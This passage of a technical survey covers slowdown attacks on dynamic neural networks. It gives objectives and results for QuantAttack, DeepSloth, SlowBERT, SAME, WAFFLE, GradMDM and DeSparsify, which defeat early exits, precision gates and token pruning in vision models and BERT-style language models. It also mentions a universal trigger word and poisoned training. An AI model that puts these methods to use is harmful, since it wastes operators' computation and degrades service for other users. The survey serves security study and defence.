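SnaPEA, a 2018 accelerator design by Akhlaghi and colleagues, also ends sums early, but its exact mode introduces no errors. *Mixture-of-Rookies* (2022) explains that SnaPEA relies on layers whose inputs are never negative and sorts each neuron's weights from largest to smallest. Once the positive weights are used up, the running total can only fall, so SnaPEA can stop as soon as it drops below zero.

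Suppose a neuron has weights 2, 1, −4, −1 and −1. If all five inputs are 1, the running totals are 2, 3 and −1, and the sum stops after three multiplications. If the first two inputs are 2 instead, the totals are 4, 6, 2, 1 and 0, and all five multiplications run. After ReLU, the output is zero in both cases. So even a gate that guarantees the right answer can still be made to do extra work, and an attacker may be able to add that work without changing anything that later layers receive. SnaPEA also has a predictive mode, which compares a partial sum with a calibrated threshold, much as DyVEDeep does.

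The closer ordinary sums come to the threshold, the smaller the change an attacker needs. *Threshold-Based Early Stopping of Accumulations in Neural Networks with Binary Activation* (2026) plots the running totals of neurons that end up positive or negative, and finds that the two groups overlap for most of the sum. This overlap makes early prediction difficult and probably means that many sums lie near any threshold an engineer might choose. Adding the largest contributions first separates the groups sooner, but Ganapathy and colleagues decided against ordering weights by size because the irregular memory access would have cancelled the savings.

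Different inputs force the full computation when a neuron has two possible outputs. *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit* (2026) analyses a neuron that computes part of its sum and stops if the result is far enough from zero in either direction. Here an attacker wants partial sums close to zero, where the sign is still in doubt. A neuron with $n$ inputs normally needs $2n$ operations, and the full path with the gate needs $2n+1$ because the gate adds one comparison. Engineers are still building gates of this kind into hardware. *BitFair* (2026) describes a low-power vision chip that ends sums early using learned thresholds.

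Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Precision Gating*, vary the number of bits instead. Their method splits each activation of $B$ bits into its $B_{hb}$ most significant bits and the rest. It computes every output from the significant bits, and where the result exceeds a learned threshold, it adds the contribution of the remaining bits. If a share $Sp$ of the outputs stays at low precision, the average number of bits is

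$$B_{\text{avg}} = B_{hb} + (1 - Sp)(B - B_{hb})$$

Zhang and colleagues treat computation as proportional to $B_{\text{avg}}$. An attack that pushed every output above its threshold would make $Sp$ zero and raise the average to $B$, so an attack can increase computation by at most a factor of $B/B_{\text{avg}}$. For a small ResNet with $B=3$, $B_{hb}=2$ and 90.1% of outputs at low precision, this factor is 3/2.1, or about 1.4.

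This design wastes little computation when it fails to skip work, because the second step reuses the result of the first. SeerNet, an earlier method, uses a low-precision pass only to predict which outputs matter, then computes those from scratch. If it predicts that all of them matter, it has to run both passes in full.

Scalable-effort classifiers set the amount of computation for a whole input. In *Scalable-effort Classifiers for Energy-efficient Machine Learning*, Venkataramani, Raghunathan and colleagues arrange classifiers in a chain of increasing complexity. Each stage contains several classifiers, each biased towards one class, and the chain stops when they agree closely enough. An input on which they disagree too much at every stage would go through the whole chain. On ordinary inputs, the method reduced operations by a factor of 2.79, energy by 2.3 and running time by 1.5.

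The table gives the ceilings that follow from these designs. They are calculations from the published savings, and no attack has reached them.

| Design | Unit | Ceiling relative to ordinary inputs | Ceiling relative to no gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyVEDeep | Running time | 1.9–2.4× | 1.05× |
| Precision gating | Average bits | 1.2–1.9× | 1.0× |
| SeerNet, as rebuilt by Zhang and colleagues | Average bits | 1.2–1.4× | 1.7–1.8× |
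| Scalable-effort chain, if the last stage costs as much as the original classifier | Operations | At least 2.8× | Above 1× |

SeerNet's ceiling in the third column is low only because SeerNet saves little to begin with. The figures in bits may understate an attack's effect on running time. Zhang and colleagues wrote special code for the second step of precision gating, and this code ran up to 8.3 times faster than ordinary dense code in a layer where 99% of outputs skipped that step. An attack that removed the skipping would remove this speedup, although the first step would take as long as before.

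### QuantAttack

The best direct evidence comes from a gate on precision in LLM.int8(), a quantisation method in the popular Hugging Face software library. Quantisation represents a network's numbers with fewer bits. LLM.int8() multiplies most activations in 8-bit precision, but keeps outliers, the few activations that are much larger than the rest, in 16-bit precision to protect accuracy.

The gate sets precision column by column. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a row of numbers, so a column holds one feature across all patches. If any value in a column has a magnitude above 6, the whole column goes through 16-bit multiplication, so one outlier in one patch raises that feature's precision in every patch.

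Baras, Zolfi and colleagues (2023), in *QuantAttack*, used this rule against two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT. Their attack, which has access to the weights, takes the four largest values in each column and adjusts the pixels to push any of those values still below the threshold towards 70. A second term in the objective keeps the classifier's scores close to the original ones. Each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, or twice that when a single perturbation had to work on every image. The table compares the results with those for clean images.

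| Model and attack | Outliers | GPU time | GPU energy | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, separate perturbation per image | 16.8× | +8.8% | +6.9% | +17.2% |
| DeiT, separate perturbation per image | 5.3× | +9.0% | +5.5% | +29.1% |
| ViT, one perturbation for all images | 3.1× | +3.0% | +3.7% | +2.5% |
| DeiT, one perturbation for all images | 2.3× | +3.3% | +2.6% | +12.4% |
| ViT, sponge examples | 1.2× | +1.6% | −0.9% | +0.9% |
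| DeiT, sponge examples | 1.6× | +2.6% | 0.0% | +6.3% |

The attack clearly controls the gate. It multiplied the outliers in ViT by almost 17, while about 90% of the predictions on both models stayed the same. Random noise had no such effect, and sponge examples had very little, so an attack apparently has to be designed for the gate it targets. But the user would wait only about 9% longer, less than two milliseconds per image on ViT.

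This is partly because the attack reached only a small part of the network. ViT has 12 blocks with six quantised layers each, and new outliers appeared in only 9 of these 72 layers, three in each of the last three blocks. Baras and colleagues trace this to the normalisation steps, which rescale the activations by learned factors before some of the multiplications. These factors are below one in the feed-forward part of the first nine blocks, so they shrink the values there, and they stay low in the attention part throughout the network. Ordinary training thus happens to protect most of the network's gates.

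When the researchers allowed changes so large that the image looked like noise, time rose by 25%, energy by 12% and memory by 70%. The increase in memory may be the more serious problem for a service that fills its GPUs close to capacity. On four other models, for object detection, image captioning and speech recognition, the per-image attack added between 0.2% and 4.9% to GPU time, though Baras and colleagues did not tune the attack for those models.

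The column rule also affects other people's requests. When a server processes several images as a batch, their rows share a matrix, so an outlier in one image raises that column's precision for all of them. A single attacked image increased memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two but by only 3.5% in a batch of 16, because ordinary images in larger batches already put outliers in many of the columns.

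The attack depends heavily on access to the target model. Perturbations made for one of the two models increased outliers on the other by only 10 or 11% and did not slow it down. Perturbations made for both at once increased GPU time by about 7% on each, so an attacker who can narrow the target down to a few known models may not need to know which one is running. As a countermeasure, Baras and colleagues limited the use of 16-bit multiplication. This removed most of the added outliers without reducing accuracy on clean images, but the owner has to choose the limit for each model and system.

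QuantAttack therefore confirms that small changes to an image can steer a precision gate, but it gives little evidence that doing so exhausts the system. In the gate it attacks, one large value opens a whole column, whereas DyVEDeep's saturation gates open one neuron at a time. This might make DyVEDeep harder to push to full effort. However, its neighbour gates are closer to QuantAttack's target, since each large activation affects several positions around it.

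### Tampering with the threshold instead of the input

Research on the security of approximate computing mostly concerns attackers who change the machine. Islam (2019), in *On the (In)security of Approximate Computing Synthesis*, maliciously modifies the circuit design. Yellu and Yu consider attackers in manufacturing or assembly who alter which bits the hardware approximates, which data it stores imprecisely, or the threshold at which it switches between precise and approximate modes. They are mainly concerned with lost accuracy, so their attacker increases approximation, whereas a slowdown attacker would reduce it.

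*Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes attacks on the error monitor, the precision threshold and the component that tunes accuracy, generally for denial of service or reverse engineering. These attacks also modify the system, so they show that the threshold is a sensitive point but not whether someone who controls only the input can exploit it.

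Yellu and Yu's defence, which could be relevant to crafted inputs, replaces the single switching threshold with two and chooses at random among several approximate circuits. They could reduce the overhead to 6% more chip area and 8% more power. Two thresholds might make the gate less predictable for inputs that land between them, but an attacker who can push a value well past both would still get full precision every time. QuantAttack, for example, aims for 70 when the threshold is 6.

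## Can an attacker stop a network from exiting early?

QuantAttack had to open each precision gate separately and reached only 9 of 72 layers. An early exit controls far more of the computation at once. A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers, and stopping at one of them skips all the layers after it. To make the network run every layer, an attacker has to get the input past every exit, but an input that passes only the first few still adds computation.

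Two designs appear in most experiments on images. The Shallow-Deep Networks method can add exits to almost any existing classifier, while MSDNet is an architecture designed around early exits. Both have skip-only gates.

### When a network stops

Let $F_i(x)$ be the list of probabilities that exit $i$ assigns to the possible classes. Under a confidence rule, which Shallow-Deep Networks use, the network stops at the first exit whose largest probability is above a threshold $T$. MSDNet instead uses the entropy of the whole list,

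$$H(F_i(x)) = -\sum_j F_i^{(j)}(x)\,\log F_i^{(j)}(x)$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. The network stops once the entropy falls below a threshold.

A patience rule stops the network based on agreement between consecutive exits, rather than on the probabilities. A counter goes up by one whenever an exit predicts the same class as the exit before it, and resets to zero when they disagree. The network stops when the counter reaches $C$. *BERT Loses Patience* (2020) proposed this rule for language models, in a system called PABEE.

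*SlowBERT* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the rules with an enthusiastic film review that three exits rate as positive, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.65 and 0.91. With $T = 0.8$, the confidence rule stops at the third exit. A patience rule with $C = 2$ also stops there, because the second and third exits each agree with the one before.

### DeepSloth

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested whether slightly altered images could stop a network from exiting early. Ordinary adversarial examples did little to prevent this. One attack, which maximises the average error over all exits, made three Shallow-Deep Networks stop earlier than usual, because the exits assigned high confidence to the wrong class.

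Their own attack, DeepSloth, aims for uncertainty instead:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\bigl(F_i(x+\delta),\, \bar y\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The sum runs over the early exits, and $\bar y$ is the uniform prediction, which gives each of $m$ classes a probability of $1/m$. $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. A uniform prediction has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so it meets neither kind of exit threshold.

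The attack follows the gradient of this sum in 30 steps, each of which moves every pixel value by 0.002. The budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (just under 8 on a scale from 0 to 255), which is half of what QuantAttack allowed.

Hong and colleagues introduced a measure called efficacy to compare networks with different numbers of exits. They plot the share of inputs that have finished against the fraction of the network's full computation used, and take the area under the curve.

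For example, suppose a network has four blocks of equal cost with an exit after each. Of 100 images, 40 stop after the first block, 30 after the second, 20 after the third and 10 at the end. The curve passes through 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0+0.4}{2} + \tfrac{0.4+0.7}{2} + \tfrac{0.7+0.9}{2} + \tfrac{0.9+1}{2}\right) = 0.625$$

If an attack sends all 100 images to the end, the area falls to 0.125, which is the area under the sloping line over the last block. With $n$ equal blocks, the average share of the network that runs is $1 - \text{efficacy} + 1/(2n)$, which is 0.5 before the attack and 1 after it.

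The table gives efficacy and accuracy for three networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The owner set the thresholds to save as much computation as possible while losing at most 5% of the network's best accuracy.

| Network and images | No attack | One perturbation per image | One per class | One for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
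| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 / 85% | 0.06 / 17% | 0.82 / 32% | 0.85 / 65% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 / 55% | 0.06 / 7% | 0.41 / 21% | 0.58 / 46% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 / 88% | 0.01 / 13% | 0.47 / 35% | 0.62 / 65% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 / 57% | 0.00 / 2% | 0.20 / 28% | 0.31 / 47% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 / 87% | 0.01 / 12% | 0.60 / 30% | 0.73 / 61% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 / 57% | 0.02 / 6% | 0.21 / 27% | 0.33 / 47% |

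Perturbing each image separately reduced the networks' efficacy by 90 to 100%, while random noise of the same size reduced it by at most 3%. MSDNet's efficacy of 0.06 is probably the lowest that network can reach, since it is the same on both sets of images. A barely visible change to an image can make a skip-only network do nearly all the work it was designed to avoid, and the evidence for this is much stronger than for any attack on sparsity or precision.

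However, the resulting slowdown depends on how much computation the network skips on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 has an efficacy of 0.77, meaning that ordinary images run roughly a quarter of the network, so the attack multiplies the work by about four. On Tiny ImageNet, the same network has an efficacy of 0.39 before the attack, which multiplies the work by only about 1.6.

### Perturbations that an attacker can reuse

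Each of DeepSloth's 30 steps runs the network forwards and backwards, so an attacker who perturbs images one at a time does far more computation than the attack adds for the victim. A universal perturbation, which works on any image, avoids this. Hong and colleagues computed one in 2 seconds from 250 training images, but it lowered efficacy by only 0.04 to 0.15 in the table's settings, so most of the savings remained.

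Perturbations made for a single class worked better, probably because images of one class have more in common. To use one, the attacker has to know roughly what the camera will see.

Attackers without the victim's weights had mixed results. Images made for an MSDNet lowered the efficacy of the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.63, but images made for VGG-16 only lowered MSDNet's from 0.89 to 0.87. Images made for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred categories, also lowered the CIFAR-10 VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63. Images made for MSDNet also reduced the computational savings of SkipNet, which has no exits, from about 50% to 32%, so it used 36% more computation than usual.

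### What "1.5 to 5 times" is measured against

Hong and colleagues also tested an MSDNet split between a small device and a data centre. The device runs the network up to the first exit and sends the image to the data centre only if the prediction there has low confidence. They estimated that a round trip to a nearby data centre takes about 11 milliseconds. Without an attack, the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images, so the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 7.4 milliseconds for Tiny ImageNet. Under attack, it sent 96% and 99.97%, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds for both datasets.

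The paper's abstract describes this as amplifying latency by 1.5 to 5 times. Compared with ordinary latency, the factor is about 20 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for Tiny ImageNet. Gu and colleagues explain that the abstract's figure compares the added latency with the attacker's own computing time, roughly 2 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU. The added delays are about 10.5 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 3.6 for Tiny ImageNet, or 5.3 and 1.8 times the attacker's computing time, which roughly matches the abstract's range. However, an appendix presents the same figure as an increase in the device's response time.

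The factor of 20 is a poor measure of the danger to the device, since every image would take 11 milliseconds without the split. It matters more to the data centre, which receives about 19 times as many images as its owner planned for.

### Attacks on text

Three attacks from 2023 target the language model BERT, which many services use to classify text, and its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa. The standard versions have 12 layers, with an exit after each. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the attacker has to search for substitutions that delay the exit.

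SlowBERT first removes each word in turn to see which ones affect the exit most. It then tries replacing those words with near-synonyms or with misspellings such as a swapped pair of letters. It scores each candidate text by

$$100\,P - \mathcal{L}\bigl(F_P(x),\,\bar y\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the layer at which the text exits. A later exit always wins, and between two texts that exit at the same layer, the one with the less certain prediction wins. Because this score uses the exit layer itself, it works for patience rules too. With DeepSloth's objective in the same search, a patience rule of $C = 3$ on ALBERT delayed the average exit for film reviews only from layer 4.3 to 5.5, compared with 9.2 for SlowBERT.

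In the black-box version, the attacker sends many ordinary texts, sorts the response times into clusters, and treats each cluster as an exit. In the experiments, this method found the correct number of exits and identified which exit a given text took with at least 85% accuracy. The table shows the results for ALBERT on film reviews. The last two columns compare the white-box slowdown, counted in layers, with the maximum any attack could achieve.

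| Exit rule | Ordinary exit layer | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Slowdown | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.85 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 4.2× | 8.1× |
| Confidence 0.90 | 1.9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 4.7× | 6.3× |
| Confidence 0.95 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 4.4× | 5.2× |
| Patience 3 | 4.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 2.1× | 2.8× |
| Patience 5 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 1.7× | 1.9× |
| Patience 7 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 1.4× | 1.5× |

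So hiding the weights and the exit layer gave almost no protection. But Zhang and colleagues ran these experiments on their own server, and on a public service, network delays and other users' requests would probably make the timing harder to measure. The search also took 72 queries per review with a threshold of 0.90. The finished text adds about seven layers of work each time the attacker sends it, which is no more than the work of four additional ordinary reviews. The search would therefore be worthwhile only if the attacker reused the same text many times, or if a limit on requests made the work added by each one matter.

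*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents SAME, which attacks thresholds and patience together. One part of its objective pushes every exit towards a uniform prediction. The other gives each exit a target class different from the previous exit's. In a task with two classes, the targets alternate so that the patience counter keeps returning to zero.

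The attack could change up to 10% of the words, and it removed about 80% of the speed-up on average across eight tasks. With only 3% of the words changed, it still removed 59 to 71% of the speed-up on BERT. On film reviews, DeeBERT, which is BERT with an entropy rule, normally ran 2.40 times as fast as the full network, counted in layers. Under attack it ran 1.10 times as fast, so it did 2.2 times as much work as it did without the attack. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attack cut the speed-up from 1.40 to 1.01, which removed nearly all of it but added only 39% to the work.

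Gu and colleagues say SAME slows networks by up to 5 times. Their main results don't support this, because no network in them ran more than 3.56 times as fast as its full version before the attack.

Chen and colleagues found that entropy and patience rules were about equally vulnerable to SAME. *BERT Loses Patience* had reported that its patience rule resisted ordinary attacks on accuracy better than the alternatives, since an attacker had to fool several classifiers at once. But an attacker who only wants delay just has to make the classifiers disagree. The underlying model mattered more than the exit rule. With the same kind of exits, RoBERTa kept a speed-up of 1.53 on film reviews under the strongest attack, down from 2.31.

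In *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) adapted two existing text attacks to the uniform target and called the result WAFFLE. They tested it on DeeBERT, PABEE and PastFuture, which also estimates what later exits would predict. On MNLI, PastFuture's efficacy fell from 0.50 to 0.05. In a network with 12 equal layers, that drop moves the average exit from about layer 6.5 to layer 11.9 and increases computation 1.8-fold.

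WAFFLE's texts also transferred, but mainly between models built on the same base. On a task of judging whether one text implies another, texts made for one PastFuture model halved the efficacy of another with a different random starting point, from 0.50 to 0.25. Texts made for a BERT version of PABEE barely lowered the efficacy of an ALBERT version, from 0.22 to 0.21.

A universal trigger for text is easy to find. Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words at the start of film reviews and kept the one that delayed exits the most, which was "unable". Adding it once reduced efficacy by 9%, and repeating it reduced efficacy by 18%. Anyone could use such a trigger without effort, but most of the computational savings would remain.

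### Do larger savings make a network more vulnerable?

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex mechanisms, which save more computation, are more vulnerable. PastFuture lost the most efficacy, but it also started with the most. A 12-layer network that never exits early still has an efficacy of about 0.04. On a paraphrase task, WAFFLE removed 84% of DeeBERT's efficacy above that baseline, 86% of PABEE's and 76% of PastFuture's, and the order changes from task to task. DeeBERT also ran on BERT while the others ran on ALBERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exit rule.

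SlowBERT's results allow a cleaner comparison because only the threshold changes. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the ceiling on the slowdown from 5.2 to 8.1, but it also makes it harder for the attack to keep inputs from exiting, and the attack achieves its largest slowdown at a threshold between the two. A looser setting also made a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 more resistant to DeepSloth's universal perturbation. When the network's owner accepted a larger loss of accuracy in exchange for more savings, efficacy fell only from 0.89 to 0.86 under attack, compared with a fall from 0.77 to 0.62 under the stricter setting.

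An owner can therefore make a network harder to slow down by letting it exit more readily, but this makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Slowdowns from ordinary attacks

According to Gu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Varma and colleagues found that several ordinary attacks on text, which aim only for a wrong answer, also slow a network down. The study traced slowdowns in multi-exit BERT to confidence that oscillates from layer to layer. If successive exits predict positive at 0.7, negative at 0.6 and positive at 0.65, the network never reaches a confidence threshold of 0.8, and the patience counter stays at zero.

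Other experiments suggest that attacks on accuracy can also slow early-exit networks, but not reliably. TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps words for synonyms, reduced PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.19 on a question-answering task, but DeeBERT's only from 0.35 to 0.33. In Chen and colleagues' tests, TextFooler lowered DeeBERT's speed-up on film reviews from 2.40 to 1.83. But HotFlip, another attack on accuracy, raised a RoBERTa model's speed-up on detecting duplicate questions from 2.09 to 6.48.

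The difference probably depends on when the attack stops. Many text attacks stop as soon as the answer changes, which can leave the exits disagreeing. An attack that continues past that point makes the exits agree on the wrong answer, so the network exits sooner. An operator can't assume that slow inputs come from someone trying to slow the network, or that a defence against wrong answers will also prevent slowdowns.

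### Whether the answer stays correct

DeepSloth's standard version reduces accuracy by 75 to 99%, according to Hong and colleagues, but the slowdown doesn't require this loss. They also tried a target that slightly favours the correct class. With ten classes, for instance, the correct one might get 0.19 and the others 0.09 each. The network still chooses the correct class, but no exit is confident enough to stop. On the VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81% with this version and 13% with the standard one, and this version's efficacy was 0.02. The company pays for the extra computation, while most users get the same answer they would have had without the attack.

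The text attacks have not shown that an attacker can delay a network's exit while preserving its answer. SlowBERT lowered accuracy on film reviews from about 90% to 65%, and SAME lowered DeeBERT's from 90% to 64%. Neither attack was designed to preserve the answer. Chen and colleagues instead tested a version that also rewards wrong answers, which lowered accuracy to 24% with the same slowdown. Preserving the answer may be harder in text because replacing a word is a much coarser change than adjusting a pixel.

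Some of the accuracy loss may not come from mistakes by the network. In a task where the network judges whether a sentence is grammatical, WAFFLE changed "I'll work on it if I can" to "I'll task on it if me can". A network that calls the new sentence ungrammatical is right, but scoring against the original label marks it wrong. A person reading the inputs would notice such a sentence immediately. SAME's changes can be less conspicuous. In one review, it only misspelled "but" as "bujt", which kept the early layers from detecting the shift from criticism to praise.

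A service's owner usually doesn't know the correct answers, so even a large drop in accuracy may go unnoticed until users complain. The owner can more easily monitor the layer at which each input exits. An attack that sends nearly every input to the last layer greatly changes the distribution of exits, whether the answers are right or wrong.

### Poisoned training and generative models

An attacker who controls a network's training can disable its exits in advance. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list two such attacks on image networks: EfficFrog (2023), which needs partial control of the training, and an attack by Huang and colleagues (2024), which needs full control. According to Gu and colleagues, the 2024 attack both prevents exits and makes each layer require more computation, as sponge poisoning does. This combination could do more damage than a crafted image that only prevents early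 exits, but it requires the network's owner to trust a malicious supplier.

Large language models with early exits make a separate exit decision for each token. There seems to be no published slowdown attack on these exits, and an attacker may not gain much from one. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) points out that the speed-up is small when few tokens can exit early, and that newer models have less of the redundancy that early exits rely on. Some tokens have to run almost to the last layer to maintain output quality.

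If a fifth of the tokens exit halfway through the network, for example, the average token uses 90% of the layers. An attack that prevents every early exit would then increase computation in those layers by only 11%.

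## Can an attacker switch skipped layers, channels and tokens back on?

Early exits skip the final layers of a network. Other gates work within the network, skipping individual layers, dropping some of a layer's channels, or discarding parts of the image partway through. To restore all the computation these gates skip, an attacker has to open dozens or even thousands of them with a single perturbation.

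### From on-off decisions to smooth scores

SkipNet has one gate for each block of layers. SACT applies Graves's halting rule within each group of blocks in a ResNet, so that computation can stop early on easy parts of an image. ManiDP drops channels, the feature maps that make up a layer's output, when they seem redundant for the current image.

As in SkipNet, many of these gates run a computation when a score $G_i(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.5. Attacks replace the on-off decision with this smooth score and minimise something like

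$$\gamma\,\|\delta\|_2^2 \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \min\bigl(G_i(x+\delta),\,\tau\bigr) \;+\; \mu\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second rewards higher gate scores, with a weight $\lambda_i$ that reflects how much computation each gate controls. The reward for each score stops growing at the threshold, because raising the score of an open gate adds no computation. The third term keeps the network's output $f$ close to its original value, and attackers who don't need to preserve the output leave this term out.

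Neither engineers nor attackers can use gradients on a gate that jumps between on and off, so engineers often build a smooth version to train the gate, and attackers can then reuse it.

*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) was the first published attack of this kind on adaptive networks. It uses the network's intermediate outputs as a proxy for energy use and, according to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, pushes them towards a state in which every block runs. On some images it restored all of the skipped operations, but on average it restored only some of them.

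### Opening many gates at once

According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the 2022 attack GradAuto extended the method from layers to channels. It also changed how the attacker combines the gates' gradients. *GradMDM* (Pan, Foo and colleagues, 2023) explains why this change is necessary and proposes two corrections.

The plain objective spreads the perturbation's effect too evenly across gates. Suppose two closed gates have scores of 0.40 and 0.20, and the perturbation budget allows the attacker to raise their sum by 0.12. The plain objective weights both scores equally, so they might rise to 0.46 and 0.26, and neither gate opens. Pan and colleagues instead reward $\min(G_i,\tau)^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha = 4$. The slope of this reward is proportional to $G_i^3$, so it is eight times as steep for the first gate as for the second. The scores then rise to about 0.51 and 0.21, and the first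 gate opens.

Opening new gates can also close old ones. In an image with only two pixels, for example, an open gate's score might rise when the second pixel gets brighter, which is the direction $(0, 1)$, while a closed gate's score rises fastest in the direction $(2, -1)$. Moving in that second direction darkens the second pixel and may close the open gate, so the attack can switch back and forth between the two gates without making progress.

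Pan and colleagues write $g_C$ for the gradient that would open the closed gates and $g_F$ for the gradient that would raise the open gates further. When the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part:

$$g_C' = g_C - \frac{\langle g_C, g_F\rangle}{\|g_F\|_2^2}\,g_F$$

In the example, this leaves $(2, 0)$, which still raises the closed gate's score and, for a small enough step, doesn't lower the open gate's.

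*Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Tao, 2022) identifies a related difficulty. Each step of an attack may switch parts of the network on or off, so the gradient computed before a step may not match the network that runs after it.

The table gives the average share of the saved operations that each attack restored, as Pan and colleagues report it.

| Network | What it skips | ILFO, ImageNet | GradMDM, ImageNet | ILFO, CIFAR-10 | GradMDM, CIFAR-10 |
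|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | Layers | 81.4% | 99.3% | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| SACT | Layers | 91.1% | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% |
| ManiDP | Channels | 85.6% | 99.3% | 80.3% | 99.0% |
| SkipNet with reinforcement learning | Layers | 49.6% | 73.4% | 5.2% | 30.0% |

The last row shows a version of SkipNet whose gates were trained further with a reward for skipping. It saves more computation and is much harder to attack, possibly because the extra training pushes the scores of skipped blocks further below the threshold. For this network on ImageNet, most of the attack's improvement came from choosing which gates to open. Removing the conflicts alone raised the share restored from 49.6% to 54.0%, while concentrating on gates close to the threshold raised it to 69.0%.

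These percentages measure how much of the saving disappears, not how much slower the network gets. If the attacked networks normally skip 30% of their computation, as the networks Wang and colleagues described did on ImageNet, an attack that removes 73.4% of that saving makes them do about 1.3 times their usual work.

The perturbations are tiny. GradMDM's mean squared error for SkipNet on ImageNet was 0.08, or a typical change of 0.3 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. ILFO's typical change was about 0.5. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so saving the image would round away most changes of this size. The attacker would need either a stronger perturbation or direct access to the network's numerical input.

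GradMDM reduced SkipNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 36.2% when run without the term that preserves the model's output. With the term, accuracy stayed at 77.5% and the attack still restored 99.3% of the computation that skipping had saved. The attack took 100 steps and 1.2 seconds per image on a consumer graphics processor. As with DeepSloth, creating an adversarial image takes the attacker far more computation than processing it once adds for the victim.

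### Three ways to discard tokens

At the usual resolution, a vision transformer has 196 tokens, one for each image patch, plus a class token that gathers information for the final prediction. Each token draws on every other token in the attention step, so the work there grows with the square of the number of tokens. Token pruning discards less informative tokens as the image passes through the network.

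*AdaViT: Adaptive Tokens for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2021) introduced A-ViT, which adapts Graves's halting rule to tokens. In each block $l$, it reads the first number $z_j^l$ in token $j$ and computes a halting score

$$h_j^l = \sigma(a\,z_j^l + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training fixes $a$ and $b$. The token drops out once its scores add up to a threshold just below 1. With a threshold of 0.99, a token that scores 0.25 every time stops after four blocks. One that scores 0.08 reaches only 0.96 after 12 blocks, so it stays to the end. Graves's network could keep repeating its step, but A-ViT has a fixed number of blocks, which makes its gate skip-only.

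Despite the similar name, AdaViT is a different method. A small decision network in front of the transformer blocks chooses which patches to keep, which attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) to run, and whether to run each half of a block. Training replaces these yes-or-no choices with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. *AdaViT: Adaptive Vision Transformers for Efficient Image Recognition* (2021) reports that the method more than halved the computation of one transformer and lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

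ATS requires no training. It gives each token a significance score

$$S_j = \frac{A_{1,j}\,\|V_j\|}{\sum_i A_{1,i}\,\|V_i\|}$$

where $A_{1,j}$ is the attention that the class token pays to token $j$, and $V_j$ is the information that token $j$ passes on. The scores add up to 1. ATS lays the tokens end to end along a line, each as long as its score, and keeps every token that lies under one of a set of evenly spaced points. For example, four tokens with scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and points at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 leave only two tokens, because three points land on the first. If every score is 0.25, all four tokens survive.

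The attack therefore depends on the method. *DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) pushes A-ViT's running totals towards zero, AdaViT's choices towards "keep", and ATS's scores towards a uniform distribution. It alters each image separately, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, and adds a loss term to preserve the prediction.

In *SlowFormer*, Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues train a single patch that works on every image. To attack A-ViT, they reverse the sign of the terms in A-ViT's training that encourage early halting.

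The table compares the two attacks on small transformers that need 4.6 billion operations per image without pruning. The papers used different sets of ImageNet images, so accuracies can be compared only within a row.

| Pruning method and attack | Operations (billions) | Savings restored | Added operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT, DeSparsify | 3.57 → 4.6 | 100% | 29% | 92.8% → 91.8% |
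| A-ViT, SlowFormer | 3.7 → 4.6 | 99% | 24% | 78.8% → 2.3% |
| ATS, DeSparsify | 3.09 → 4.20 | 74% | 36% | 88.5% → 88.2% |
| ATS, SlowFormer | 3.1 → 4.0 | 60% | 29% | 79.2% → 1.0% |
| AdaViT, DeSparsify | 2.25 → 3.27 | 44% | 45% | 83.6% → 82.5% |
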